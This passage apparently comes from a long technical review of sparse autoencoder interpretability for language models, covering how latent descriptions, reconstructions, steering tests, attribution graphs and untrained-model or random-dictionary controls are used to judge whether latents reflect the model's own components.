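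Papers that score descriptions of latents use "precision" and "recall" the other way round. Gao and colleagues count a description as precise if the latent is active wherever the description predicts it, which is the latent's recall for the concept the description names. One of their examples, a description made of short token patterns, had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. The latent was active almost every time one of the patterns occurred, but the patterns accounted for only 56 percent of its activations. An overly broad description also looks the same in the data as a latent with poor recall, so if a latent labelled "stop" misses most uses of the word, either explanation is possible.

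Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided this by not using a description. They gave a language model 15 snippets that activated a latent, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the latent. If the snippets mentioned watermelons, the new texts would too. The latents they tested came from a dictionary of 1 million latents for a middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B.

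Of the 1,347 latents with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, only 82 (about 6 percent) were active on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. To check that the new texts were fair, people compared some of the texts that had failed to activate a latent with the original snippets, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79 percent of these failures indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83 percent for texts that had activated the latent. So a clear meaning doesn't guarantee good recall.

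The figure for the whole dictionary could well be worse, because Tian and colleagues excluded 79 percent of the latents they sampled. These latents were either too rare to provide 15 snippets or stopped responding when the snippets were shortened. Average recall was also lower in larger dictionaries, which absorption by more specific latents would help explain.

### Descriptions of current open models

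The public website Neuronpedia has automatic descriptions of latents for the Gemma 3 models. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested whether such descriptions hold in other languages. Serbian is useful for this test because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other. Karne ran 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian through Gemma-3-27B and recorded which of 16,384 latents were active at the end of each sentence.

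Overlap here is the number of latents active on both texts divided by the number active on either. Averaged over all layers, it was 0.39 for an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and 0.13 for unrelated sentences. If each text had 15 active latents, the paraphrases would share about eight and the unrelated sentences three or four. When only the alphabet changed, the overlap was 0.73. Many latents therefore respond to meaning across languages, as the Golden Gate Bridge latent did.

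The descriptions were less reliable. Karne selected latents that were active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase and whose description named a topic or meaning. These latents failed to activate on Serbian versions of the same sentences up to four times as often as on an English rewording. They failed on Serbian in Cyrillic up to 1.35 times as often as on the same text in Latin letters. The first comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, since Karne chose latents that responded to English and Russian. The second doesn't have this bias, and it shows that a latent described purely by topic can also depend on the alphabet. The gap grew in later layers.

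In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models to describe latents without any example texts. They added a latent's direction to the model's internal vectors while it processed a fixed prompt, and trained the later layers to write the latent's description. The training descriptions came from Neuronpedia. Their quality varies a lot, so the researchers kept only those that another model rated coherent, specific and well supported.

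At layer 16 of the 27-billion-parameter model, the new descriptions agreed with Neuronpedia's for 56 percent of 1,000 latents that the model had not seen in training. Agreement was 80 percent for latents near the start of the dictionary, which Matryoshka training pushes to cover general concepts. Such specific descriptions should rarely agree by chance, so the direction itself must carry information about what the latent responds to. But a description can agree with Neuronpedia's and still be wrong. With equal amounts of training data, agreement fell from 49 percent at layer 16 to 20 percent at layer 53. Cunningham and colleagues and Karne also had difficulty with latents from late layers.

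Qian and Scherrer (2026) provide evidence from purely pretrained models in *Language Defaults Before Content*. They studied how the base versions of Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B settle on an output language. For Gemma, they took the average difference between vectors from prompts that lead to two different languages, and measured how much of it a weighted sum of 50 latent directions could reproduce. Fifty random directions would reproduce about 2 percent in a 2,560-dimensional space.

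For closely related pairs, Swedish against Norwegian Nynorsk and Russian against Ukrainian, 50 latents reproduced 91 to 95 percent of the difference at layers 24 and 25. They did much worse with the model's switch to English at layers 15 and 16, where they reproduced only about half. Using 100 latents barely helped. So the dictionary contains a compact description of a fine distinction between neighbouring languages, but not of a more basic choice that the model makes earlier. (Which of these differences affects the output is a separate question.)

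The same study found that published dictionaries differ greatly in how accurately they reconstruct the original vectors. Qian and Scherrer scored each one as 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction error's length to the original vector's length. At the last token of their prompts, the Gemma SAEs scored 0.90 to 0.96, those from *Qwen-Scope* 0.45 to 0.73, and a suite for Llama 0.26 to 0.55. At 0.26, the error is almost three quarters as long as the vector. Even if its latents are described well, a dictionary with that score captures only a small part of what the vector contains at that position.

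### Models of board games and DNA

Recall is hard to measure for most concepts in ordinary text because nobody has a complete list of where they occur. Games avoid this problem. In chess, for example, a program can work out the true board after each move from the list of moves. Karvonen and colleagues used this in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (2024), where they trained SAEs on two small transformers that had learned only to predict the next token in records of chess or Othello games.

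For each fact about the board, such as a knight standing on a particular square, they found the latent with the best F1 score. F1 combines precision p and recall r as 2pr/(p + r), so it is high only when both are. The Arabic latent in the worked example would score about 0.70. They also tried to rebuild whole positions using only latents with very high precision. Many latents corresponded to facts about the board, though neither the model nor the SAE had received a board as input. But linear probes trained on the true positions recovered the board more accurately from the same vectors, so the dictionaries captured only part of the information that was there in linear form.

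Evo 2 allows a similar test on a much larger scale. It was trained to predict the next nucleotide, or DNA letter, in genomes from all domains of life. In *Genome Modeling and Design Across All Domains of Life with Evo 2*, Brixi and colleagues (2025) compared its latents with annotated genomes. Some latents matched the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of genes, and others matched elements of protein structure. One responded to prophages, which are viral genomes inserted into bacterial DNA, and to short sequences that bacteria copy from viruses as part of their immune defence.

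Genome annotations are less complete than the record of a chessboard position, so an activation outside a known prophage could be a false positive or an unrecorded virus. Bricken and colleagues had the same problem with a latent that responds to DNA sequences quoted in ordinary text. They compared it with a simple rule that flagged runs of the letters A, T, C and G. In nearly all the sampled cases where the two disagreed, the text did contain DNA, and the rule had missed it because of a space or a punctuation mark.

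## Whether the model's own computation uses the components

A latent can track a concept perfectly without affecting the model's predictions. Suppose a vector has two coordinates and every later layer uses only the first. A latent with the direction (0, 1) might be active on exactly the texts about tennis because an earlier layer stored that information in the second coordinate, but removing the latent would not change any prediction.

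A latent can also affect the output in ways unrelated to its description. For example, removing a latent with the direction (0.6, 0.8) would change the predictions through its first coordinate, even if only the second is related to tennis. The effect therefore has to match the latent's description. Researchers have looked for such effects by replacing whole vectors, changing single latents, and tracing how latents influence each other.

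### Replacing the vector with its reconstruction

If the active latents contain everything that later layers use, replacing the original vector with its reconstruction should hardly raise the next-token loss. When Gao and colleagues tested this on GPT-4, the recovered-loss score was 98.2 percent, but the resulting loss was equivalent to that of a model trained with only 10 percent of GPT-4's compute.

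A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Suppose the model's loss is normally 2.0 and rises to 12.0 when the experimenter sets the vector to zero. Suppose also that training a model with a tenth of the compute raises its loss by 0.2.

| Loss with the reconstruction | Loss recovered | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2.2 | 98% | 10% |
| 2.4 | 96% | 1% |
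| 3.0 | 90% | 0.001% |

The score depends on the baseline. If the experimenter inserted the average vector instead of zeros and the loss rose only to 7.0, the reconstruction in the second row would score 96 percent instead of 98.

The linear scale can also understate how much a reconstruction leaves out. A model learns common words and basic grammar early in training, and each of these lowers the loss a lot. Later improvements come from rarer knowledge and are much smaller, although they take far more compute. A reconstruction could therefore omit a large share of a model's components, most of them rare, and raise the loss by only a few tenths.

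The compute figure requires a curve relating compute to loss, which is hard to fit well, and many papers don't report the numbers needed for the conversion. A figure of 10 percent also doesn't mean that the SAE found 10 percent of the features. Still, the compute figure is less misleading than the other one, and it shows a large loss of ability from replacing the vectors at a single layer.

Explained variance is only a rough guide to this damage. Gao and colleagues found a regular relationship between squared error and the rise in loss when they held the number of active latents fixed and varied the dictionary's size. That relationship can fail to hold when the method changes. *ReSAE* (2026) describes SAEs that learn only what remains of a layer's vector after a linear prediction is subtracted. In Pythia-1.4B, these SAEs explained less variance than ordinary ones but preserved the model's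 predictions better when several layers were replaced at once. Delisle and Tan got a similar benefit by handling a model's dominant direction separately and training the SAE on the rest. With the same number of active latents, their reconstructions did up to 44 percent less damage to the model.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

The missing part of the vector could be harmless noise, or it could be components that the dictionary has not learned yet. It could also be something that no sparse sum would capture. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to separate these possibilities using published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They fitted a matrix B that predicts the SAE's error from the original vector, which splits the vector into three parts:

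x = x̂ + Bx + n

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, Bx is the part of the error that a linear map can predict, and n is the rest.

A missing latent would leave a predictable error. If a dictionary has no latent for Novak Djokovic, the error on a tennis report about him includes the Djokovic direction, and a linear map can estimate how much of it is present. Engels and colleagues found that B predicted between 15 and 72 percent of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE, and about half in a typical case. The predictable share shrank as dictionaries grew, as expected if larger dictionaries include some of the missing latents.

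The other part, n, stayed about the same size in the middle layers as the dictionaries grew, provided the number of active latents did not change. Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on the two parts separately. The SAE trained on n left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the one trained on Bx, and its latents scored about five points lower for interpretability. These small differences suggest that n contains fewer undiscovered latents than Bx, but they don't rule out that it contains some.

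Some of n might come from the SAE instead of the language model, because choosing which latents are active is a nonlinear step and the encoder sometimes chooses badly. Engels and colleagues tested this by keeping the dictionary fixed and searching for better activations with a slower method. The total error fell slightly and n hardly changed, so a poor encoder is probably not the main cause of n. Gao and colleagues had suggested that part of the error might be unstructured noise. Shi and colleagues point out that fitting a floor to the error doesn't show what causes it, since ordinary training failures and structure that suits a sparse dictionary badly both add to the error.

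The model seems to use n, whatever it is. Engels and colleagues added each part of the error back to the reconstruction in Gemma 2 9B and measured how much of the lost predictive accuracy returned. Both parts helped roughly in proportion to their size. If n were noise that later layers did not use, adding it back would not have helped.

Researchers have also disagreed about whether SAE errors are unusually harmful. According to Engels and colleagues, Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that these errors raised the loss more than random changes of the same length. If SAE errors are unusually harmful, SAEs tend to miss exactly what matters. Later work instead compared the errors with steps in the direction of the difference between two real activation vectors, and the errors no longer raised the loss more. They seem to be about as harmful as other changes that resemble real activations.

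### Switching latents off and turning them up

Replacing a whole vector doesn't show what any one latent does. Cunningham and colleagues tested smaller groups of latents on a task called indirect object identification. After a sentence about Alice and Bob going to a store, the model reads that Alice gave a snack to someone, and it should predict "Bob". The experimenters also ran the model on a version with "Vanessa" in Bob's place and recorded the activation of every latent at layer 11 of Pythia-410M. They then ran the original sentence again and changed the vector at each position to

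x′ = x + Σ (z̄_j − z_j)·a_j

where z̄_j is the activation of latent j in the Vanessa version, z_j is its activation in the original, and the sum covers only the latents chosen for editing. Adding only the change keeps reconstruction damage out of the result.

An automatic search over 50 examples ranked the latents by how much changing each one brought the model's predictions closer to those for the Vanessa version. To bring the predictions equally close, the experimenters had to change fewer latents than principal components, and the total edit was smaller. A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty had no such advantage. This is evidence that sparsity helped isolate what the model uses for the task. However, the sparser dictionaries never brought the predictions as close to the target, because their reconstructions lost some of the relevant information.

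Removing a single latent can also affect predictions in a sensible way. When Cunningham and colleagues removed a latent that is active on apostrophes, the model's prediction of the letter "s", which often follows an apostrophe, fell the most. This result bears directly on next-token prediction, as does the earlier test of Pythia latents and their matched tokens.

Templeton and colleagues instead increased the activation of latents in Claude 3 Sonnet. They clamped a latent, holding its activation at a chosen value while the model generated text, and compared the answers with normal ones.

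| Latent | Activation, relative to its usual maximum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 times | The model describes itself as the bridge |
| Transit infrastructure | 5 times | The model mentions a bridge where it otherwise would not |
| Errors in code | 3 times | The model invents an error message for correct code |
| Errors in code | −5 times | The model ignores a real bug and predicts the output of the corrected code |

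The researchers had described these latents only from the texts that activate them, and then intervened on texts where the latents were mostly inactive. The descriptions correctly predicted the effects of these interventions, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to the original texts. But the interventions set the activations several times higher than any that occur naturally. They therefore show that a direction can produce a behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on that direction or that less extreme activations work in the same way.

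Large effects from removing a latent also require careful interpretation. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that deleting one latent from the reconstruction could raise perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by 17 percent. But on average, 47 of the 50 latents with the largest effects had no match in a second SAE trained on the same vectors.

They attribute this to the latents that rebuild a model's dominant direction, which partly cancel each other. For example, 6.25·(0.8, 0.6) + 6.25·(0.8, −0.6) equals (10, 0). Deleting the second latent leaves (5, 3.75), so the later layers receive a large value in the second coordinate, which was originally zero. When Delisle and Tan removed only the parts of these latents that lay outside the dominant direction, this still caused 88 to 100 percent of the average damage in the four models they checked. The damage came mostly from the broken cancellation,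 so the size of an ablation effect alone is poor evidence that a latent is a component of the model. The two Gemma 2 models, where the dominant direction is weaker, did not have this problem.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

If latents are the parts a model computes with, we might expect them to be good at detecting concepts and steering the model's output. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared them with other methods on 500 concepts, taken from the published labels of Gemma SAE latents. It used the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

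For detection, each method scored texts with and without a concept, and some of the texts without it used a related word in another sense. The result is the probability that a text with the concept scores above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, another language model gave each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. Wu and colleagues combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any rating is zero.

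| Method | Uses labelled examples? | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | No | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| One direction trained for both tasks | Yes | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average vectors | Yes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | No | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent that best fits the examples | Yes | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.940 | 0.098 |
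| Word counts | Yes | 0.914 | – |

The latents with matching labels did badly at detection, but Wu and colleagues closed most of the gap by using the labelled examples to choose a latent, so much of the failure came from the labels rather than the dictionary. Detection was also rather easy on these examples. Simple word counts did almost as well as the best latents, so small differences near the top of the table don't mean much.

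In two other 2025 studies, one by Subhash Kantamneni and co-workers and one by Google DeepMind, supervised probes also matched or beat SAEs at detecting known concepts. One reply is that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts nobody has thought to look for, since a probe needs labelled examples of a concept that someone has already named. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this difference and regard the two approaches as complementary. This is a reasonable defence of SAEs as a research tool, but it doesn't explain why a dictionary of the model's own components should lack a latent that tracks a familiar concept as well as a probe does. One possible explanation is that the dictionary splits the concept among several latents.

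The steering scores are harder to interpret. Prompting has an advantage because the model's developers trained it to follow instructions. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE latents, so a direction that detects a concept well can steer poorly. This is possible because overlapping features can have different directions for detection and steering. A poor steering score is therefore weak evidence that a concept has no direction in the model. But the difference between average vectors, which takes almost no computation, also steered better than the latents, and this counts against the claim that SAEs find the directions that matter most.

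Later studies traced part of the problem to the choice of latents. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) scores each latent by whether turning it up promotes the tokens most aligned with its direction. Dropping low-scoring latents improved steering; the control was to drop the same number at random. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents whose activations correlate best with a behaviour are often not the best for producing it.

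Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the published labels with better ones. They matched latents for Gemma 2 9B to tags, such as "baseball", that people had put on posts in eleven Stack Exchange forums, and kept the closest matches. On several forums, steering with these latents came close to the AxBench score for LoRA, a light form of finetuning, although prompting was still better. Filtering the latents by their effect on the output made little difference, so latents chosen only for being active on posts with a given tag could usually push the model towards that topic. This is fairly good evidence that well-matched latents do more than correlate with their concepts. But it covers only common topics and the best matches, and the concepts were probably easier than the original ones, since prompting also did better on them.

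SAEs that are more interpretable tend to be better for steering, but the association is weak. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models and ranked them by interpretability and steering performance. The rank correlation was 0.30, which means that in a random pair of SAEs, the more interpretable one also steered better about 65 percent of the time. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active latents, and there was no clear link at 520 or more. Selecting the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token improved steering by about 50 percent compared with selecting them by an earlier output score, but the association with interpretability disappeared.

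Steering some latents barely changes the model's output. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tested latents in a 9-billion-parameter model after discarding those with almost no effect on the output. Of the remaining latents, 2.7 percent at layer 20 and 46 percent at layer 36 did not reach the target response at any strength tested. Later latents have fewer layers left in which to act, so their higher failure rate may reflect their position as much as their quality.

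### Following latents from input to output

A component that the model computes with should have causes as well as effects. Cunningham and colleagues looked for both in Pythia. They started from a latent in layer 5 that is active on tokens inside parentheses and predicts a closing parenthesis, then searched earlier layers for latents that cause it to activate. The result is a circuit, a chain of components that together produce a behaviour.

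In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues' latent for functions that add numbers responds to the input and affects the output. When the model computes the result of code with such a function, this latent has one of the ten largest attributions, which estimate how much each active latent contributes to the output. To test whether the model uses the latent, the researchers clamped it to five times its maximum activation while the model processed code that multiplies 1 by 2. The model's output was 3 instead of 2, with an explanation that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

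The latent therefore responds to the right code, contributes to the normal answer and can change that answer in the predicted way. Few latents have passed all three checks. The example covers only one layer, so it does not show how earlier layers recognised the addition or how later layers carried it out.

An attribution graph extends this kind of analysis to many layers. It shows the active latents as points and their direct effects on each other as arrows. With transcoders and fixed attention weights, an earlier latent i adds

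z_i·(a_i · w_j)

to the input of a later latent j, apart from a scaling factor for normalisation. Here z_i is the earlier latent's activation, a_i is the direction it writes, and w_j is the direction that latent j reads.

In an invented graph for the closing parenthesis, the input to the final latent is 4.0, of which 2.3 comes from a latent for an open parenthesis, 0.9 from one for dates in brackets, and 0.8 from an error term. The error term is whatever the transcoders did not reproduce. It has no description, so a fifth of the input is unexplained. In a longer chain, the inputs to the other latents also include error terms, and the unexplained share can grow at every step.

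Engels and colleagues note that circuit analysis relies on large error terms, which make the circuits harder to interpret. They tried to explain the error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B using SAE reconstructions of the components that feed into it, but could account for only about 10 percent of it. Holding the attention weights fixed leaves another gap, because the graph shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that position.

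### Reading a latent's role from the weights

One can also work out what a latent should do without running the model on any text. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared latents with the matrices that the model itself uses to read and write its vectors. They did this for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models in three ways:

- The latent's reading direction, multiplied by the table of token embeddings, gives the input tokens that should activate it.
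- Its writing direction, multiplied by the unembedding vectors, gives the output tokens it should promote.
- Its writing direction, multiplied by the query and key matrices of the next layer, indicates how it should affect attention. The query side affects what a position looks for, and the key side affects how much attention it receives from later positions.

Liu and Deng counted a latent as semantic if its top tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. On the output side, about a quarter of the latents in the Gemma models qualified, mostly in the early and late layers. This share depends on cut-offs they set partly by inspection, so the pattern across layers is more informative than the exact number. In Llama's early layers, many latents responded to particular input tokens but almost none pointed to particular output tokens.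 By the last layer, over half pointed to output tokens. The difference between the models may arise because Llama has separate matrices for reading and predicting tokens, while Gemma uses the same one for both.

They then tested the predictions by removing latents on the texts that activated them most. They paired each semantic latent with a control that was active at the same position and had a writing direction of the same length. In 88 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the layer and model, removing the semantic latent changed the score of its predicted token more than removing the control did. This test is easier to pass than it looks because anything written to the residual stream has a direct path to the output. A direction closely aligned with a token's unembedding vector will therefore tend to change that token's score even if no layer in between uses it.

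The attention results are more informative because they involve a specific computation in the next layer. Liu and Deng picked out latents that should make a head focus on a few targets, and others that should attract attention from many positions. When they removed a latent of the first kind, the median change in the predicted attention pattern was at least 43 times that for a matched control. For the second kind, it was at least 9 times. They chose latents with unusually strong predicted roles and tested each on the texts where it was most active, so the ratios provide little evidence about a typical latent in ordinary text.

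In most layers of the Gemma models, latents without a clear link to output tokens were more strongly connected to attention than latents with one. A description based on words would miss much of what these latents do. Some latents may therefore be part of the model's computation even though they look meaningless in lists of activating texts. Other latents look meaningful in such lists but may be by-products.

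## Comparisons with untrained models and random dictionaries

A latent can look meaningful because next-token training created a meaningful component, as claimed, or because text itself is so structured. The most direct control is an untrained network of the same design.

### Dictionaries of untrained models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of five versions of each model.

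| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | Pythia's random starting values | Pythia's random starting values |
| Re-randomised | Random, on the trained scale | Random, on the trained scale |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Trained | Random, on the trained scale |
| Noise control | A new random vector each time a token occurs | Trained |

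A Llama 3.1 model described 100 latents per SAE, and the score measured how well it could use a description to tell which highlighted tokens activated the latent. In Pythia-6.9B, the descriptions scored about as well for the three untrained versions as for the trained model, while the noise control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the untrained versions scored lower than the trained ones. Explained variance was also often similar between trained and untrained models. The share of prediction loss recovered isn't useful for this comparison, because an untrained model predicts very badly with or without the SAE's reconstruction.

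The latents differed between the trained and untrained models. In the untrained versions of Pythia-6.9B, one latent was active on "trainers", whether the word meant shoes or people, and another on "Stark", in both "Starkville" and "Tony Stark". Latents like these are easy to describe because each responds to a single token. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent responded by computing the entropy of its activation over tokens, which is zero if only one token activates it and grows as the activation spreads over more tokens. This entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models but tended to stay lower in the untrained versions.

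High entropy alone doesn't indicate meaning, since the noise control had it at every layer. But in Pythia-6.9B, only the trained version had latents that were active on many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions well. In the untrained versions, descriptions generally got worse as a latent covered more tokens. This is decent evidence that training produces more abstract latents, though an average description score doesn't show this difference.

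Two earlier comparisons, Bricken and colleagues' work on a one-layer transformer and Karvonen and colleagues' study of chess models, did find a clear gap in favour of trained models. Chess is harder for an untrained network because no single move in the record gives the position of all the pieces, so the network has to work it out. In ordinary text, a reader can learn a lot about the subject from a single word such as "papers".

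### How sparse structure survives random weights

Suppose a vector is the sum of two components, z1·a1 + z2·a2. Multiplying it by any matrix W gives

W(z1·a1 + z2·a2) = z1·(W a1) + z2·(W a2)

The coefficients stay the same even though the directions change. If z1 was large only on texts containing "papers", it still is, so an SAE trained on the new vectors can find a latent with the same meaning. The residual stream also carries each token's original vector forward.

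The size of the dictionary probably matters too. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. With 64 latents per dimension, the SAEs for Pythia-6.9B had about 262,000 latents, or about five for each token in the vocabulary, whereas those for Pythia-70M had about 33,000, too few to give every token its own. That may be part of why the untrained versions caught up in larger models.

The equation covers only matrix multiplication, but transformers also contain nonlinear functions. Heap and colleagues therefore made artificial vectors from 512 sparse features in 256 dimensions and passed them through a small random network with a ReLU. An SAE could reconstruct the outputs from a sparse code, but it did almost as well when the inputs were Gaussian noise with no features in them. So random networks may create apparent sparsity as well as preserve sparsity already in their inputs. Heap and colleagues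 leave open which effect matters more in untrained transformers. Either way, reconstructing vectors from a few latents is weak evidence that a model learned sparse components.

### What appears during pretraining

The Pythia developers published checkpoints, copies of each model saved at many points in training, so researchers can also watch latents form. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, from step 0 to step 143,000, the end of training. Each latent in these crosscoders has a separate direction for each checkpoint instead of each layer, and the length of that direction indicates how strongly the latent is present at that checkpoint. To check this, they trained linear probes at each checkpoint to predict when a latent was active, and the probes made smaller errors where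 the direction was longer.

In the middle layers, some latents were present from the start, dipped around step 128 and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Before that, the loss fell quickly while the model learned little more than how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow it. In the first two layers of Pythia-160M, most latents existed from the start, which fits the idea that random networks mainly preserve information about single tokens.

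More complex latents tended to form later in training. In Pythia-6.9B, latents that respond to the previous token formed between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction latents mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000. They respond when a token is repeated and help predict what followed it last time, such as "Nadal" after a second "Rafael". But across 100 randomly chosen latents, the correlation between rated complexity and when the latent was strongest was only 0.31.

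Ge and colleagues also tested whether these latents contribute to predictions. To continue "The teachers near the desk" with "are" instead of "is", a model has to ignore the nearer noun. Latents for plural nouns appeared first, and latents marking the end of phrases like "near the desk" came later. Removing a few tens of latents disrupted the model's performance on this and two other tasks. This supports the claim more directly than a description score does, because the latents formed during next-token training and the model's predictions depended on them.

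Other studies of checkpoints agree on the general pattern. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared Pythia after 1 billion and 286 billion tokens of training and found that detectors for particular tokens gave way to detectors for grammatical groups, such as nouns formed from verbs. This shift continued after the model's accuracy had levelled off. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) reports that particular categories appear at clear thresholds in training time and model size. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) applied SAEs to Pythia-160M's unembedding matrix instead of its activation vectors, and found that an SAE fitted to the final matrix failed to reconstruct matrices from early in training.

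A crosscoder could make checkpoints look more alike than they are, because it computes each latent's activation from all the checkpoints together. *Features have life history. And we should care* (Stecher, Radovanović et al., 2026) avoided this by training separate SAEs at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M and matching latents that were active on the same tokens. New latents appeared about 40 times faster per step in the first 1 percent of training than afterwards. Roughly a third of the latents that lasted were already weakly active at step 0, before training.

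The activation patterns of these lasting latents were largely in place by step 1,000, but their directions were not. In Pythia-160M, removing all 51 of them raised the loss by 0.90. Keeping them with their directions from step 1,000 raised it by 0.96, so using the old directions was no better than removing the latents. Even for these latents, training seems to have set the directions that the finished model uses.

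However, each of these SAEs was trained on only 4,000 batches of 64 vectors, which for Pythia-160M is about five vectors per latent. Stecher and colleagues also counted only latents active on at least 0.5 percent of tokens. Their results therefore concern very common components, many of which relate to where words begin and end, and can't be extended to a component as rare as one for Wimbledon.

### Recovering features that are known in advance

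Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers also test SAEs on artificial vectors built from known features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the features and added up about 20 of them to make each vector. It gave every SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents per vector, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

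| SAE design | Recovered, all features equally frequent | Recovered, frequencies vary widely |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

When the features had equal frequencies, the three unsuccessful designs explained about 67 percent of the variance. One of them, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. An SAE can therefore reconstruct vectors fairly well even when almost all of its directions are wrong.

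This test has unusually many active features for its number of dimensions. In compressed sensing, the number of dimensions needed to recover k active features out of m is estimated as k·ln(m/k) times an unknown constant. Without the constant, the estimate is about 101 for this test, which has only 100 dimensions. For an SAE with 73,728 latents and 160 active in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, it is about 980. But crowding doesn't explain why some designs failed when all features were equally frequent, since TopK found nearly every feature in the same data.

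The results for varying frequencies are less bad than they look, because a dictionary can miss most features and still cover most activations. The SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common features. In the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 7 to 9 percent of features produce between 50 and 60 percent of all activations, and the most common 43 percent produce nearly 99 percent. The London boroughs missing from Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries fit this pattern, since the concepts without latents were the rare ones.

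Korznikov and colleagues first used artificial features that were independent of each other, then repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with correlated and hierarchical features. TopK again did best. With 100 latents active, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.83 for TopK and between 0.38 and 0.50 for the other designs.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used the same benchmark to check how well common SAE scores reflect recovery of the true directions. Sparse probing scores, which measure how well a few latents can detect a concept, tended to be higher for SAEs that had recovered the true directions better. But with 16 latents per probe, nearly every trained SAE scored above 99 percent on single features, although their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Another common test, which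 measures how well removing latents corrects a biased classifier, gave a perfect dictionary a lower score than 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

All of these experiments assume that sparse features exist. They show how often SAEs would find such features and whether the usual scores would reveal a failure to find them, but not whether language models have such features.

### Partly random dictionaries for trained models

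Heap and colleagues randomised the language model. In their other experiments, Korznikov and colleagues kept a trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE:

- In a *frozen-decoder* SAE, the writing directions are random and never change. The encoder trains as usual.
- In a *frozen-encoder* SAE, the reading directions are random and never change. The thresholds and the writing directions train.
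- In a *soft-frozen* SAE, the writing directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. The encoder trains as usual.

They trained these and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens. The table gives their results for BatchTopK with 160 active latents, averaged over three runs.

| Model and test | Full SAE | Soft-frozen | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
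|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 2 2B, layer 12** | | | | |
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| **Gemma 2 2B, layer 19** | | | | |
| Explained variance | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Probing | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Editing | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| **Llama 3 8B, layer 16** | | | | |
| Explained variance | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
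| Probing | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Editing | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best latent for a concept, and guessing gives 0.5. In the editing test, experimenters transfer some latent values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The editing score averages success at changing the chosen fact and at leaving the others unchanged.

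Descriptions were also nearly as good, scoring 0.88 for soft-frozen latents and 0.90 for ordinary ones at layer 12 of Gemma. Even in the frozen-encoder SAE, about 30 percent of latents scored above 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

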